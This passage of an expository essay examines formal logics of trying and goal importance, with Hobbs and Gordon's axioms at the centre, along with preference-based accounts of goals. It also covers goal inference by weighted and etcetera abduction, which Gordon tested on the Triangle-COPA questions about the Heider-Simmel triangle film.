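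The Hobbs and Gordon definition may handle the case as Davidson tells it. The climber wishes to be rid of the weight, but he hasn't adopted letting go as a subgoal, and the subgoal rule's etcetera literal allows for that. The definition does much worse if the climber decides to let go in one minute and the horror of that decision makes his hand slip immediately. He then has letting go as a subgoal, and having it causes his grip to loosen. Only the condition `agentOf(a, act)` could still exclude the case, and the 2010 paper doesn't define that predicate. If it applies to anything a person's body does, the slip counts as a successful attempt. If it applies only to what a person does deliberately, the definition gives the right answer but relies on an unexplained notion of deliberate action that is close to trying.

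The axiom for success has the same problem. If Ann studies so hard that she collapses in the exam hall, and the professor passes her out of pity, then her attempt to pass caused her to pass, so by the axiom she succeeded. Most people would say instead that she was lucky, as they would about the student whose professor was making a protest.

The usual remedy is to require that the goal cause the action "in the right way", but it is difficult to explain what that means. Ludwig suggests that the intention has to guide the action as well as start it. This would exclude the climber, who has no control over his hand as it opens. Hobbs and Gordon could probably express some version of this requirement, because they describe agents as monitoring their plans and changing them when things go wrong. The gap matters less for a program that infers goals than for a philosophical definition, because such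 cases are rare and the ordinary explanation is usually right. The exceptions matter most in settings such as courtrooms, where the verdict may depend on whether someone let go or slipped.

### A logic built on attempts

Instead of defining an attempt by its causes, a logic can take attempts as basic and define actions in terms of them. Lorini, Herzig and Castelfranchi (2006), in *Introducing Attempt in a modal logic of intentional action*, do this for basic actions, which are actions such as raising an arm that a person doesn't perform by doing something else. Each basic action has execution preconditions. For raising an arm, these are that nothing has paralysed the arm or tied it down. Writing `pre` for the preconditions, their definitions amount to:

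```
i performs the action         =  attempt(i, action) ∧ pre(action)
i fails to perform the action =  attempt(i, action) ∧ ¬pre(action)
```

If a person's arm is free, trying to raise it is enough to raise it. If a rope holds the arm down, trying may move it a few centimetres. If the arm is paralysed, trying has no effect on the outside world, and nobody else can tell that the person tried. *BDI Logics* (Meyer, Broersen and Herzig, 2015) states the principle behind Lorini and Herzig's work as "can and attempts implies does".

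The principle holds only if "can" means that every relevant condition is in place at the time. A good darts player can hit the bullseye in the ordinary sense, but often tries and misses. To save the principle, the preconditions would have to include everything the player can't guarantee, down to the exact angle of release. They would then play the same role as the rest of a causal complex. Lorini and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by keeping basic actions close to bodily movements. They treat turning on a light as a complex action, in which the person flips a switch and relies on the circuit to light the bulb. Ann's passing the exam is complex in the same way, since she relies on the examiner. She may therefore succeed in every basic action, writing each answer she attempts to write, and still fail the exam.

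Their logic also separates the effects of an attempt from the effects of a completed action. For example, someone points a loaded gun at a victim and tries to pull the trigger, but something is holding the gunman's hand. The attempt can frighten the victim even though the trigger never moves, but the gunman must complete the movement to wound the victim. An observer needs this distinction because a failed attempt can still change what other people believe and do.

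One axiom of this system is that an agent attempts an action exactly when the agent has the goal of attempting it. This gives the right result for the climber who means to let go in one minute. He doesn't have the goal of attempting it now, so he isn't attempting anything when his hand slips. But the logic doesn't explain what an attempt is, and the axiom rules out the case of someone who has the goal of making an attempt now but can't bring himself to start.

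Paralysis is a harder case for Hobbs and Gordon, because their definition requires a real action. They reply that lifting an arm can be broken into steps, and that a paralysed man carries out only the first, which is willing the arm to move. Ludwig objects to acts of will in general, because people usually know what they intend and he finds in himself no intention to perform such an act. This objection carries some weight against the Hobbs-Gordon axioms in particular, since willing would have to be a subgoal that the man wants as a means to raising his arm, and few people would say that they want to will something. Ludwig proposes instead that the man has set his intention in motion, which happens in him and is not a further action that he chooses. To adopt this view, Hobbs and Gordon would have to relax the condition that the agent performs an act as a means.

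### Trying without wanting to succeed

Under Hobbs and Gordon's definition, people try to do only what they want to do, but they don't have to expect success. Someone who buys a lottery ticket is trying to win, because she wants to win and believes that having a ticket belongs to some causal complex for winning. Holguín and Lederman agree that she is trying to win, but think the definition ties trying too closely to wanting.

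In one of their examples, a woman pushes against a brick wall as hard as she can, certain that it won't fall. She may be doing it for exercise, or to prove that the wall is strong. She doesn't want the wall to fall and might be horrified if it did, but it still seems natural to say that she is trying to push it over. Some philosophers reply that she is only pretending to try. Holguín and Lederman answer by imagining that she is demonstrating the wall's strength to shareholders of a company that builds walls. If she were only pretending to try, the demonstration would be a fraud, because it would prove nothing about the wall. This answer seems right. After the demonstration, people would say that she tried to push the wall over and failed, even though everything went as she hoped.

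In their second example, failure is likely but not certain. A player has about a 1% chance of beating a much stronger friend at chess. The friend would be devastated to lose, and equally devastated to find that the player wasn't trying. The player doesn't care about winning for its own sake, so the best course is to try as hard as possible and hope to lose.

The Hobbs and Gordon definition gives the wrong answer in both cases because it requires a goal that the agent lacks. Its belief condition is easier to satisfy, since the woman at the wall may well believe that her push belongs to some causal complex for the wall's falling, such as one that includes ten other people pushing. But Holguín and Lederman also describe someone who tries to trisect a 60-degree angle with only a straightedge and compass, knowing that mathematicians have proved it impossible. This person may be trying in order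 to show a class how the construction fails. An impossible result has no causal complex, so someone who understands the proof can't believe that any step belongs to one.

Ludwig defends the view that trying to do something requires intending to do it. He considers a person who will receive a million euros for trying to run a mile in under five minutes, whether or not she manages it. She has a reason to try but apparently no reason to succeed. Ludwig replies that if trying requires an intention to succeed, the money gives her a reason to form that intention too. An intention can therefore be worth having even when success is worthless or impossible. This view is consistent, but it implies that the woman at the wall intends to push it over, which sounds much less natural than saying that she is trying to. Lorini and colleagues reject this view. They borrow a similar case, in which Brett promises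 Belton fifty dollars for attempting a chess problem, and their logic allows Belton to have the goal of attempting it without intending to solve it.

A theory for inferring goals can accept these cases and still keep a link between trying and wanting to succeed. Holguín and Lederman suggest that the link holds for a rational person whose reasons for trying are all reasons for succeeding. Ann is such a person, because all her reasons for trying are reasons to pass. The goal condition could become a separate defeasible rule in the style of Hobbs and Gordon: someone who tries to do something normally wants to do it. The rule's etcetera literal would fail when the person has a reason for trying that isn't a reason for succeeding. Given only that Belton was bent over the chess problem, a program would infer that he wanted to solve it. It would withdraw the inference when given the information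 about the fifty dollars.

### Two targets that cannot both be hit

In *Two Faces of Intention*, the philosopher Michael Bratman discusses what he calls the Simple View, that a person who does something intentionally must have intended to do it. His best-known case against it is a video game. An ambidextrous player plays two linked games at once, guiding a missile towards a target with each hand. She knows she can't hit both targets, because hitting either one shuts down the other game. She goes for both because it improves her chance of hitting one. In a version in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the system shuts down if both targets are about to be hit together, and the player accepts this slight risk for better odds.

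In Ludwig's account of Bratman's argument, the player is trying to hit target 1 and trying to hit target 2, because each target separately guides one of her hands. This is a perfectly rational way to play. Suppose that trying to hit a target required intending to hit it. She would then intend to hit target 1 and intend to hit target 2. If it is rational to intend one thing and rational to intend another, it should be rational to intend both together. But she knows that hitting both is impossible, and it is irrational to intend what one knows to be impossible. Since she isn't irrational, she can't intend to hit each target, although she is trying to hit each. If she hits target 1, she does so intentionally without having intended to hit that target in particular, which contradicts the Simple View.

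Intentions differ from attempts because people rely on their intentions when they make further plans, and a set of plans that can't all be carried out is useless for that purpose. Attempts don't have to be compatible in this way. It can be worth making several even though at most one of them can succeed. A student who applies for two full-time jobs is doing much the same thing.

Ludwig rejects the description of the player because he thinks she is trying to hit one target or the other, and guiding a missile towards each is only her method. He compares her with a player who loses unless she hits both targets. That player's hands might move in the same way, but she would be trying only to hit both together, so guiding a missile towards a target isn't the same as trying to hit it. He adds that if it is irrational to intend two things known to be incompatible, it is equally irrational to try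 to do both. Holguín and Lederman offer a counterexample to this last claim. A darts player has learned that she hits the bullseye most often when she tries not to hit it and aims about a foot above it. When she needs a bullseye, it is rational for her to try to hit it by trying not to hit it.

Bratman's description is more convincing than Ludwig's as an account of everyday speech. If someone asked the player mid-game whether she was trying to hit the left-hand target, she would say yes. But Ludwig's comparison shows that an observer can't tell from her hands alone whether she wants one hit or two, and would have to know the rules of the game.

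Hobbs and Gordon can easily accept Bratman's description, because their definition of trying requires goals, not intentions, and their goals can conflict. The player can therefore have both hits as subgoals of winning. But when she hits target 1 and wins, the axiom implies that she failed to hit target 2, because she was trying to hit it and never did. People would say that the game ended before she could hit target 2, and that by then she didn't need to. A better definition of failure would exclude attempts that end early because the agent has already achieved their purpose.

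## Ranking goals by importance

Suppose Ann wants to pass logic and also wants to see her friends on Tuesday. To advise her, an assistant that plans her week has to determine which matters more to her. Hobbs and Gordon derive a goal's importance from the structure of a person's plans. Roughly, the higher a goal is in the plan, the more it matters, so they have to decide what goes at the top.

### Thriving as the top-level goal

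The subgoal rule explains why Ann wants to study, given that she wants to pass. It can't explain where the first goal in the chain comes from. Hobbs and Gordon avoid the problem by giving every agent the same top-level goal, which they call thriving:

```
agent(a)  →  ∃ e: goal(e, a) ∧ thrive'(e, a)
```

Hobbs and Gordon assume that an agent continually carries out and revises a single plan, whose purpose is to thrive. All its other goals come from its beliefs about what will cause it to thrive. Ann's causal beliefs, which the theory can already represent, then explain why she wants a degree. They accept that this doesn't settle which goal should take priority, but they treat that as a planning problem.

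Hobbs and Gordon deliberately leave open what thriving consists of. For most people it includes staying alive, eating and having pleasant experiences, but people also risk death to rescue accident victims, and a religious ascetic may live in pain for the sake of eternal life. Any definition would build one view of the good life into rules meant for everybody. Hobbs and Gordon instead want the theory to supply terms that each culture or person can use to state their own view. This seems sensible, since a machine could then learn what a particular person counts as thriving without any change to the axioms.

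The printed axiom is weaker than the idea behind it, though. It makes thriving a goal of every agent, but the theory needs a further axiom to make every other goal a subgoal of thriving. That axiom would be hard to satisfy, because a subgoal is something the agent believes helps to *cause* the higher goal. An evening with friends is part of what thriving means to Ann, but she may not expect it to cause any thriving later. To cover such goals, the theory would have to let a subgoal be either a part or a cause of the higher goal.

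### Whether any behaviour counts as goal-directed

Hobbs and Gordon say that all of an agent's actions can be seen as subgoals in its plan to thrive. They attribute dysfunctional actions to false beliefs about what leads to thriving. One objection is that the theory could explain any action. If Ann burns her lecture notes, an observer can always suppose she believes burning them will help her thrive.

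Utility theory, which represents what people want by assigning a number to each outcome, has the same problem. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that any history of behaviour fits a utility function that rates that history above all others. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. These purchases fit a utility function that values apples more than oranges, but they also fit one that assigns a value of one to exactly this sequence of purchases. Only the first function helps predict what the shopper will buy next week.

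Prediction is therefore a better test than fit. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, 2024) measures how well the hypothesis that a system is pursuing a goal predicts its behaviour. A mouse that keeps moving towards the cheese in a maze scores highly for the goal of getting cheese, and one that wanders at random doesn't. By this test, the goal of thriving explains nothing if no one says what thriving involves, because it then predicts nothing. The hypothesis that Ann wants to pass her exam does much better, since it predicts that she will study and turn up.

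Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure is objective, because the result depends on the formal model the researcher chooses. If a black hole replaces the cheese, the mouse ends up in it whichever way it moves, so random behaviour looks the same as optimal behaviour. It is also unclear whether a mouse heading for cheese wants that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. These are good reasons to doubt that behaviour alone can reveal one true goal. But an observer who starts with a list of plausible goals and beliefs can find that some predict Ann's behaviour much better than others. Weighted abduction can use the same kind of knowledge by putting a high penalty on the assumption that Ann thinks burning her notes will help her.

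So the objection succeeds against thriving taken alone, but not against the more specific goals. The remark about false beliefs also misdescribes everyday psychology. People say that a smoker who has tried to quit knows smoking is bad for him and does it anyway, rather than concluding that he must think it is good for him. Hobbs and Gordon could drop the claim that all actions are subgoals and lose little, because their definition of trying already allows for actions that no subgoal causes.

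### The importance axioms

The formula `moreImportant(x, y, a)` means that x is more important than y to agent a, where x and y can be goals, events, objects or anything else. The relation is normally transitive, so if a degree matters more to Ann than passing, and passing matters more to her than studying, then the degree normally matters more to her than studying. It is a partial order, so some pairs may be unranked.

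Hobbs and Gordon rank higher goals above lower ones because more replanning follows if a higher goal becomes unreachable. If Ann can't study from the textbook, she can look for another way to pass, but if she can't pass, she has to rethink more of her life. A rule that a goal always outranks its subgoals fails when a subgoal serves several purposes. If Ann has bet her brother five pounds that she will pass, passing is also a subgoal of winning the bet, and the rule would wrongly make the bet more important to her than passing.

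To prevent this, Hobbs and Gordon define an *upper bound supergoal*. For a single goal g, the definition amounts to:

```
ubSupergoal(top, {g}, a)  ↔
    goal(top, a) ∧ subgoal(g, top, a)
    ∧ ∀ h: subgoal(g, h, a) →
        ( subgoal(h, top, a) ∨ h = top ∨ subgoal(top, h, a) )
```

Here h is any goal that g serves. The condition requires each such h to be below `top` in the plan, above it, or `top` itself, so every reason for wanting g connects with `top`. The *least upper bound supergoal* is an upper bound supergoal that is a subgoal of all the others. The main importance axiom makes this supergoal more important than g.

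Suppose that Ann's plan looks like this, with each arrow meaning "is a subgoal of":

```
studying → passing → degree      → thriving
           passing → scholarship → thriving
evening with friends             → thriving
```

The scholarship pays for a summer abroad and does not affect the degree. Studying serves Ann's other goals only by helping her pass, so passing is an upper bound supergoal of studying. The degree is not one, because studying also serves the scholarship, which is neither a supergoal nor a subgoal of the degree. The only other upper bound is thriving. Passing is a subgoal of thriving, so passing is the least upper bound and outranks studying.

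The degree and the scholarship can't be upper bounds for passing either, because each rules out the other. That leaves only thriving, so thriving outranks passing, but passing and the degree are unranked relative to each other. Yet most people would say a degree matters more to a student than one of the courses that count towards it. That ranking follows from Hobbs and Gordon's own summary, that something is more important than whatever is in its service, but not from their axioms.

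If Ann wanted to pass only to get her degree, the degree would outrank passing. Her five-pound bet gives her a separate reason to pass, so that ranking no longer follows. A program therefore has to know all of Ann's reasons for wanting something before it can rank it safely, and observers seldom know them all.

The evening with friends serves thriving directly, so only thriving outranks it. The axioms don't rank it against passing, so an assistant with one free slot on Tuesday can't use them to decide how to fill it. This would be true even if Ann were indifferent to logic and devoted to her friends, because the plan would have the same structure.

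### Events, objects and likelihoods

Further axioms extend importance from goals to events. An event is *goal-relevant* to an agent if its occurrence implies that one of the agent's goals will or won't occur. Both passing the exam and missing it are goal-relevant to Ann. The event's *goal consequences* are the set of goals that it implies will or won't occur. Anything more or less important than this set is likewise more or less important than the event.

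If Ann loses her only textbook, the loss rules out studying but none of her other goals. A separate axiom ranks a set's least upper bound supergoal above the whole set, so passing outranks the set that contains only studying. Passing therefore matters more to her than losing the book.

The printed axioms can't produce the opposite kind of conclusion. Missing the exam rules out passing, and passing outranks studying, so missing the exam should matter more to Ann than studying does. Deriving this requires showing that the *set* containing passing outranks studying, but no axiom ranks a set of goals above anything. A rule that a set is at least as important as each of its members would supply the missing step.

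Objects get their importance from their goal-relevant properties and from the events they take part in. The textbook matters to Ann because she studies from it and losing it would stop her. These axioms need a similar addition, because the only rule that places something above a set requires every member of the set to be a goal. Being lost is a goal-relevant property of the book, but it isn't a goal because Ann doesn't want it.

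All these definitions rely on implication, which is too strict for most everyday situations. Skipping one evening's study makes Ann less likely to pass, but it doesn't imply that she will fail, so the axioms don't count it as relevant to passing. Hobbs and Gordon write that a more complete theory would relate an event's importance to its effect on the likelihood of the agent's goals.

In their 2014 paper, Hobbs and Gordon combine a scale of importance with a scale of likelihood to rank how serious threats are. If two threats are equal on one scale, the one that is higher on the other is more serious. But this rule doesn't rank two threats when one is likelier and the other more important. Expectancy-value theories in psychology deal with the same two quantities, and so does expected utility, which multiplies them.

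### Goals as preferences, other things equal

Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, start from preferences between whole outcomes and define goals in terms of them. They reject the simplest definition, on which an agent prefers every outcome where the goal holds to every outcome where it doesn't. A hungry monkey wants bananas, but it would be worse off with bananas and a fall on a banana skin than with many outcomes that include no bananas. Their own definition compares only outcomes that are otherwise the same:

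```
G is a goal  ↔  for every combination R of the other features:
                (G, R) is at least as good as (not G, R)
```

If at least one of these comparisons is a strict preference, and not a tie, they call G a strict goal.

Whether something counts as a goal under this definition depends on how the modeller divides outcomes into features, which Wellman and Doyle call a *framing*. Suppose someone prefers to wear a raincoat in the rain but not out of it. If the features are "wearing a raincoat" and "out in the rain", wearing a raincoat isn't a goal, because the preference reverses when the person is out of the rain. But the modeller could replace "out in the rain" with two features, "wearing a raincoat and not in the rain" and "not wearing one and not in the rain". Putting on the coat out of the rain then changes these features too, so wearing and not wearing it can be compared with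 the other features held fixed only in the rain, and wearing a raincoat becomes a goal. Wellman and Doyle suggest describing goals in more stable terms, such as being dry.

Wellman and Doyle's account goes further than the importance axioms in ranking combinations of goals. If Ann's goals are to pass and to see friends, then all else being equal, she prefers achieving both to achieving only one, and either one to neither. But the account doesn't determine which one she would choose if she could achieve only one. Wellman and Doyle prove that this is unavoidable when the features can combine freely. The goals alone support only the rankings that hold in every preference order compatible with them, and some of those orders put passing first while others put seeing friends first. The assistant therefore can't determine what to do on Tuesday from a list of Ann's goals alone.

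The two theories also define goals differently. If Ann finds logic dull, she prefers passing without studying to passing with it, all else being equal. Studying is then not a goal under Wellman and Doyle's definition, although it is a subgoal under Hobbs and Gordon's. Wellman and Doyle say that they model only the desirability of goals and set aside the commitment to pursue them. A machine needs to know Ann's subgoals to infer what she will do, and if it is meant to help her, it is also useful for it to know that she would happily skip the studying if she could pass without it.

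### What numerical utilities add and assume

A utility function does determine whether Ann should go out on Tuesday. Suppose going out would lower her chance of passing from 90% to 80%, and her utilities are 10 for passing and 2 for the evening. Staying in has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 = 9, and going out has 0.8 × 10 + 2 = 10, so she should go out. If the evening is worth only 0.5 to her, going out has an expected utility of 8.5 and she should stay in. The calculation also accounts for likelihoods, which the importance axioms do not.

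Someone has to specify the utilities, however, and Wellman and Doyle note that straightforward methods of reasoning with them appear to require a lot of computation. They see goals as a useful shortcut, because a planner can stop searching once it has found a plan that achieves its goals. Both utilities and preferences as Wellman and Doyle define them assume *completeness*, which means that for any two outcomes, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.

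Zhi-Xuan and colleagues dispute completeness. In their example, someone has to choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may neither prefer one option nor find them equally good, which leaves a *preferential gap*. They cite experiments in which people showed such gaps. The importance axioms allow unranked pairs, so they can accommodate a gap, but they can't distinguish it from missing information. An assistant needs that distinction to decide whether to ask. If Ann has a preference it hasn't learned, it can ask her. If she has none, asking won't uncover one, and the assistant shouldn't act as though it had worked out the answer.

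### Why preferences may not capture what people value

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that even a complete list of preferences would omit the reasons for them, because a preference only orders options. Two students might both choose revision over a party, one because she promised her parents that she would pass and the other because she loves logic. If the university then makes the course pass/fail and the exam trivial, the first may go to the party while the second keeps studying. Someone who knew only their earlier choices couldn't have predicted the difference. People form preferences by applying concepts such as honesty, health or beauty, which both describe an option and evaluate it.

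A utility function could include these concepts as features, with one number for promises kept and another for time spent on logic. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this is a reasonable start, but object that it still assumes people can always trade one value against another, and that it doesn't record why they accept a particular trade. They propose modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options separately under each concept, combines the evaluations as far as they can be compared, and then decides. The second stage may leave some options unranked. This models hard choices more realistically, but the assistant still has to find out how Ann combines her values.

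The practice they criticise is common in research on aligning AI systems with human values. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers and found that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, 87% used some form of utility maximisation, and 79% never defined or described what they meant by values. The sample probably inflates the first two figures, because Smart and colleagues drew it from papers that cite four influential works, three of which have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles.

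The Hobbs-Gordon axioms represent reasons better than bare preferences do, because they link each subgoal to the goal it serves. They could represent one student as revising to keep a promise and the other as revising to understand logic. But they only represent reasons about means and ends, and every chain of reasons stops at thriving. Smart and colleagues contrast *monism*, on which a single value explains the worth of everything else, with *pluralism*, on which several things, such as love, knowledge and justice, are good in themselves. The axioms are monist in form, though they don't measure thriving on any scale. A pluralist would object that Ann values her friends for their own sake, and that calling the evening a means to thriving gets her reason wrong.

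## Working back from behaviour to goals by logical abduction

To infer Ann's goal from her studying, a program has to apply the Hobbs-Gordon axioms in reverse and then choose among the explanations it finds. The method comes from research on language. In *Abduction in Natural Language Understanding*, Hobbs treats interpreting what someone says as finding the best explanation for it, and the same procedure can also explain people's actions.

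### From an act to its explanations

Suppose a program has three rules about Ann, simplified here, each with its own etcetera literal:

```
wants to study ∧ etc1  →  studies

wants to pass ∧ believes studying helps her pass ∧ etc2
   →  wants to study

wants to please her parents ∧ believes studying pleases them ∧ etc3
   →  wants to study
```

The program starts from the observation that Ann is studying and looks for a rule with that conclusion. The first rule would explain the studying if Ann wanted to study, so the program next looks for a rule that concludes she wants to. Two rules do, so the search splits into a branch where Ann wants to pass and a branch where she wants to please her parents. This process, called backward chaining, continues until no more rules apply or the search reaches a depth limit. The program then assumes any conditions it couldn't prove.

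The result is a list of sets of assumptions. Each set, combined with the rules, logically implies that Ann studies. This implication is as strict as a mathematical proof, so all the uncertainty is in the assumptions.

If there are several observations, the program finds possible explanations for each one and tries every combination of them. Suppose Ann has also bought a book of past exam papers. Wanting to pass would explain this too, so the program can merge the two assumptions that she wants to pass into one. Hobbs traces this merging to a medical diagnosis program that Pople described in 1973, which favoured hypotheses in which one cause explained several symptoms. Finally, the program ranks the sets of assumptions, and the two methods below differ mainly in how they do this.

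### Weighted abduction

Mark Stickel devised weighted abduction in the late 1980s, and he, Hobbs and two colleagues published a full account of it in 1993. Each observation has a cost, which the program adds to an explanation's total if it leaves the observation unexplained. When the program chains backwards through a rule, it passes this cost on to the rule's conditions, multiplied by a weight for each condition. The best explanation is the one with the lowest total cost.

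In an invented example, leaving Ann's studying unexplained costs 10. A rule explains it by two conditions, an approaching exam and a wish to pass, each with a weight of 0.6. Assuming both conditions costs 6 + 6 = 12, so it is better to leave the studying unexplained. But if the program's facts already include the approaching exam, it has to assume only the wish to pass, which costs 6, so this partial evidence gives the more specific explanation the lower cost.

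Merging has a similar effect. If leaving the book of past papers unexplained also adds 10 to the total cost, leaving both observations unexplained adds 20. If assuming a wish to pass would explain either observation and add 12, the program counts that 12 only once when it uses the wish to explain both.

Etcetera literals have costs too, which are lower for more reliable rules.

The method's weakness is that nobody knows what the weights should be. Shree, Liu and colleagues (2019) report in *Deep Natural Language Understanding of News Text* that critics have often called the weights arbitrary, and that Ovchinnikova, Gordon and Hobbs showed in 2013 that they can't be interpreted as probabilities. A researcher therefore can't set them by counting how often students who want to pass study.

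### Etcetera abduction

In *Commonsense Interpretation of Triangle Behavior*, Gordon (2016) replaces the costs with probabilities. He calls his method *etcetera abduction* because the program's final assumptions are all etcetera literals, each with a probability. If angry people chase the person they are angry at 20% of the time, the etcetera literal in the rule linking anger to chasing gets 0.2. When an etcetera literal is a rule's only condition, its probability is the prior probability of the conclusion, which Gordon puts at 0.01 for one character chasing another.

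An explanation's score is the product of the probabilities of its etcetera literals. Multiplying treats the literals as independent, which is rarely quite true but makes the calculation easy. Each extra assumption with a probability below 1 lowers the score, so shorter explanations score higher unless a longer one uses more probable assumptions.

Gordon's justification for these probabilities contains a slip. He describes an etcetera literal as true exactly when the rule's other conditions and its conclusion are all true. For the chasing rule, the literal's probability would then be the chance that someone is angry *and* gives chase, which is lower than 0.2 unless everyone is always angry. The 0.2 is right if the literal stands for background conditions, such as being fast enough, that are equally likely whether or not the person is angry. The program's calculations fit this second reading.

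A more practical limitation is that the program scores single explanations, when an observer may want to know how probable a goal is overall. Suppose that two explanations of Ann's studying include a wish to pass and score 0.02 each, while a third, in which she only wants to please her parents, scores 0.03. If these are the only explanations and no two of them can be true together, she probably wants to pass, because the two explanations that include that wish total 0.04. But the program ranks the explanation about her parents first. Bayesian methods avoid this problem by adding up the probabilities of all the explanations that include a given goal.

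### A hundred questions about triangles

Gordon tested the method on stories about moving shapes. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a silent animated film of about 90 seconds in which two triangles and a circle move in and around a box with a door. Viewers described a large triangle attacking a small triangle and a circle. In their account, the circle retreats into the box and the large triangle corners it there, but the circle escapes with the small triangle and they trap their attacker inside. Heider later argued that people understand the film using a commonsense theory of psychology.

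The film makes a poor test for a program, because there is no agreed list of correct answers, and because the program would first have to recognise actions in moving images. Maslan, Roemmele and Gordon therefore published Triangle-COPA in 2015, a set of 100 questions about the same three characters. Each question describes a few events, in English and in logic, and offers two interpretations. Several people had all chosen the same one as correct, so a program that guesses should score about 50%. In one question, a triangle steps outside and starts to shake, and the program has to decide whether it is upset or cold. (It is upset.)

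In question 83, the circle runs up to the little triangle and pushes it, and the big triangle chases the circle. The two choices are that the big triangle is angry at the circle, or that they are friends and the big triangle wants to say hello.

Gordon's program explains the three actions as follows. The circle approached and pushed the little triangle because it had the goal of attacking it. The big triangle chased the circle because it was angry at it. It was angry because it likes the little triangle, which the circle attacked. The explanation uses eight etcetera literals:

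```
0.3   a character with the goal of attacking another approaches it
0.1   a character with the goal of attacking another pushes it
0.2   a character that is angry at another chases it
0.9   a character is angry at whoever attacks someone it likes
0.5   the circle has the goal
0.1   the attack
0.2   the big triangle likes the little triangle
1.0   the order of the events
```

The score is 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.000054. It is an estimate of how likely this whole story was to happen in the first place, including the approach, the push and the chase, not the probability that the big triangle is angry. Any detailed story is improbable in that sense, so the score matters only in comparison with the scores of other explanations of the same events. This explanation scores highest, and it includes the correct answer.

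### Why merging favours a common cause

The goal of attacking appears twice in the explanation of question 83, once to explain the approach and once to explain the push. The attack appears three times, because the big triangle's anger also depends on it. The program merges the repeated assumptions, so 0.5 and 0.1 each enter the product once. Gordon (2025) notes in *Logical Abduction as a Computational Model of Narrative* that merging two assumptions raises the score by removing a factor from the product.

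Without merging, Gordon's figures for question 83 would give 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.015 for the approach, 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.005 for the push, and 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0036 for the chase. Their product, 0.00000027, is 200 times lower than the merged score, because three unrelated attacks are much less likely than one.

With the same numbers, one event can change the interpretation of another. If the input contains only a chase, explaining it by anger over an attack on a friend scores 0.0036. Treating the chase as something that just happens scores higher, at 0.01, so the program infers nothing about why the big triangle is running. Once the push has led the program to assume an attack, anger adds only the factors 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.036. This is more than 0.01, so the program infers that the big triangle is angry.

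But merging can go too far. Shree and colleagues found that their program sometimes treated two different things as one because they shared a property, as if a dog and a cat were the same animal because both are animals. They added two kinds of constraint. The first prevents anything from having two incompatible properties, such as being a dog and being a cat. The second prevents anything from having certain relations to itself, such as being a part of itself. Together these blocked every wrong merger in the text they were working on. A program that infers goals needs similar constraints, or it may treat two students as the same person because both want to pass.

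Merging also makes the search slow. If ten assumptions have the same predicate, there are 115,975 ways to decide which of them refer to the same thing. Gordon limited the depth of the search and kept only a short list of the best explanations, which let the program search millions of sets of assumptions in seconds for most questions.

### What the program got right and wrong

Gordon wrote 136 explanatory rules for the test, about three quarters of which give possible reasons for actions. Another 116 rules set the prior probability of each predicate. He chose all the probabilities by intuition and noted that such estimates may be biased. For each question, the program looked for both answers in its ranked list of explanations and chose the one that appeared in the more probable explanation.

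The program answered 91 of the 100 questions correctly. For 56 of those, its top-ranked explanation included the correct answer. For the other 35, the correct answer appeared only in a lower-ranked explanation, and the program chose it because the wrong answer ranked lower still or was missing. The 56 is therefore a better guide to how the program would do without two answers to choose from, as when an assistant watches a user.

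Even a correct answer doesn't show that the program identified the right goal. Gordon and Wang (2021), in *Narrative Text Generation from Abductive Interpretations using Axiom-specific Templates*, reproduce a story a person wrote for question 83. In that story, the circle pushes the little triangle out of its way while running from the police. The circle's goal is to escape, whereas in the program's explanation it is to attack. Both versions make the big triangle angry, so both lead to the same answer.

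The same paper discusses question 5, in which the circle and a triangle argue in the house. The program answered this question correctly too, but in its explanations, which Ahn and colleagues turned into English, each character was inside because it was asleep.

Seven of the nine errors involved feelings that result from the events. In question 65, for example, the circle and the small triangle are hugging when the big triangle pulls the small one away, and the program has to infer how the two feel. A programmer can easily write a rule that people may be unhappy when someone forcibly separates them from their friends. But the program only works back from observations to possible causes, and the unhappiness doesn't cause anything in the description. Gordon suggests adding an observation that the two characters feel something, which the program would then have to explain.

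Two errors involved characters who don't act, one of which was also among the seven errors about feelings. In question 100, a triangle hears a knock, goes to the door and hesitates because it feels conflicted. The logical description ends when the triangle reaches the door, so the program has no hesitation to explain. Leaving out inaction is a serious gap for inferring goals, because what people don't do is often good evidence of what they want. For example, a student who walks past the library every evening in exam week probably doesn't care much about the exam.

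The remaining error, on question 68, was due to the size of the problem. Two characters kiss a third, wave and leave, and the program should conclude that they are the third character's parents. The description has 11 parts, many with the same predicate, so the search would have taken hours.

The score of 91 is also weak evidence of how the rules would perform in new situations. Gordon wrote them specifically to answer these questions, and he stresses that Triangle-COPA is a set for developing systems, not a held-out test. The result shows that a few hundred handwritten rules can support these inferences, which the search usually finds. To find out how well the rules generalise, someone would have to write new questions and run the program without changing it.

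### The whole film

Gordon later ran a version of the program on the entire Heider-Simmel film. A person had described the film as a sequence of 76 actions, such as the small triangle opening the door or the circle shaking, and the program had 81 rules for explaining them. It processed the actions in small batches, keeping the best explanations so far as context for the next batch. This made the problem manageable, but as Shree and colleagues note, the program can miss the best explanation if the evidence for it is spread far apart. For instance, a program processing a year of Ann's actions might discard the right explanation for her buying a book in September before it reached her exam in May.

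The program's best explanation resembled the story that most of Heider and Simmel's viewers told. In 2025 Gordon explained that it did so only because he had carefully engineered the rules for this film, and that those rules would not produce humanlike interpretations of any other film or text.

The film is also unusually easy to interpret, because its makers designed the movements so that viewers would recognise the goals. Gordon compares stories to puzzles, in which the author gives the audience just enough clues to find the intended solution. His example is the six-word story "For sale: baby shoes, never worn". Readers who know it is a story infer a tragedy, but if they found the words in a newspaper's classified ads, they would more likely infer that someone was selling shoes the baby had outgrown. Ordinary behaviour is more like the ad, since nobody has arranged Ann's evening in the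 library to help an observer work out why she is there.

### Which parts of the theory the tests used

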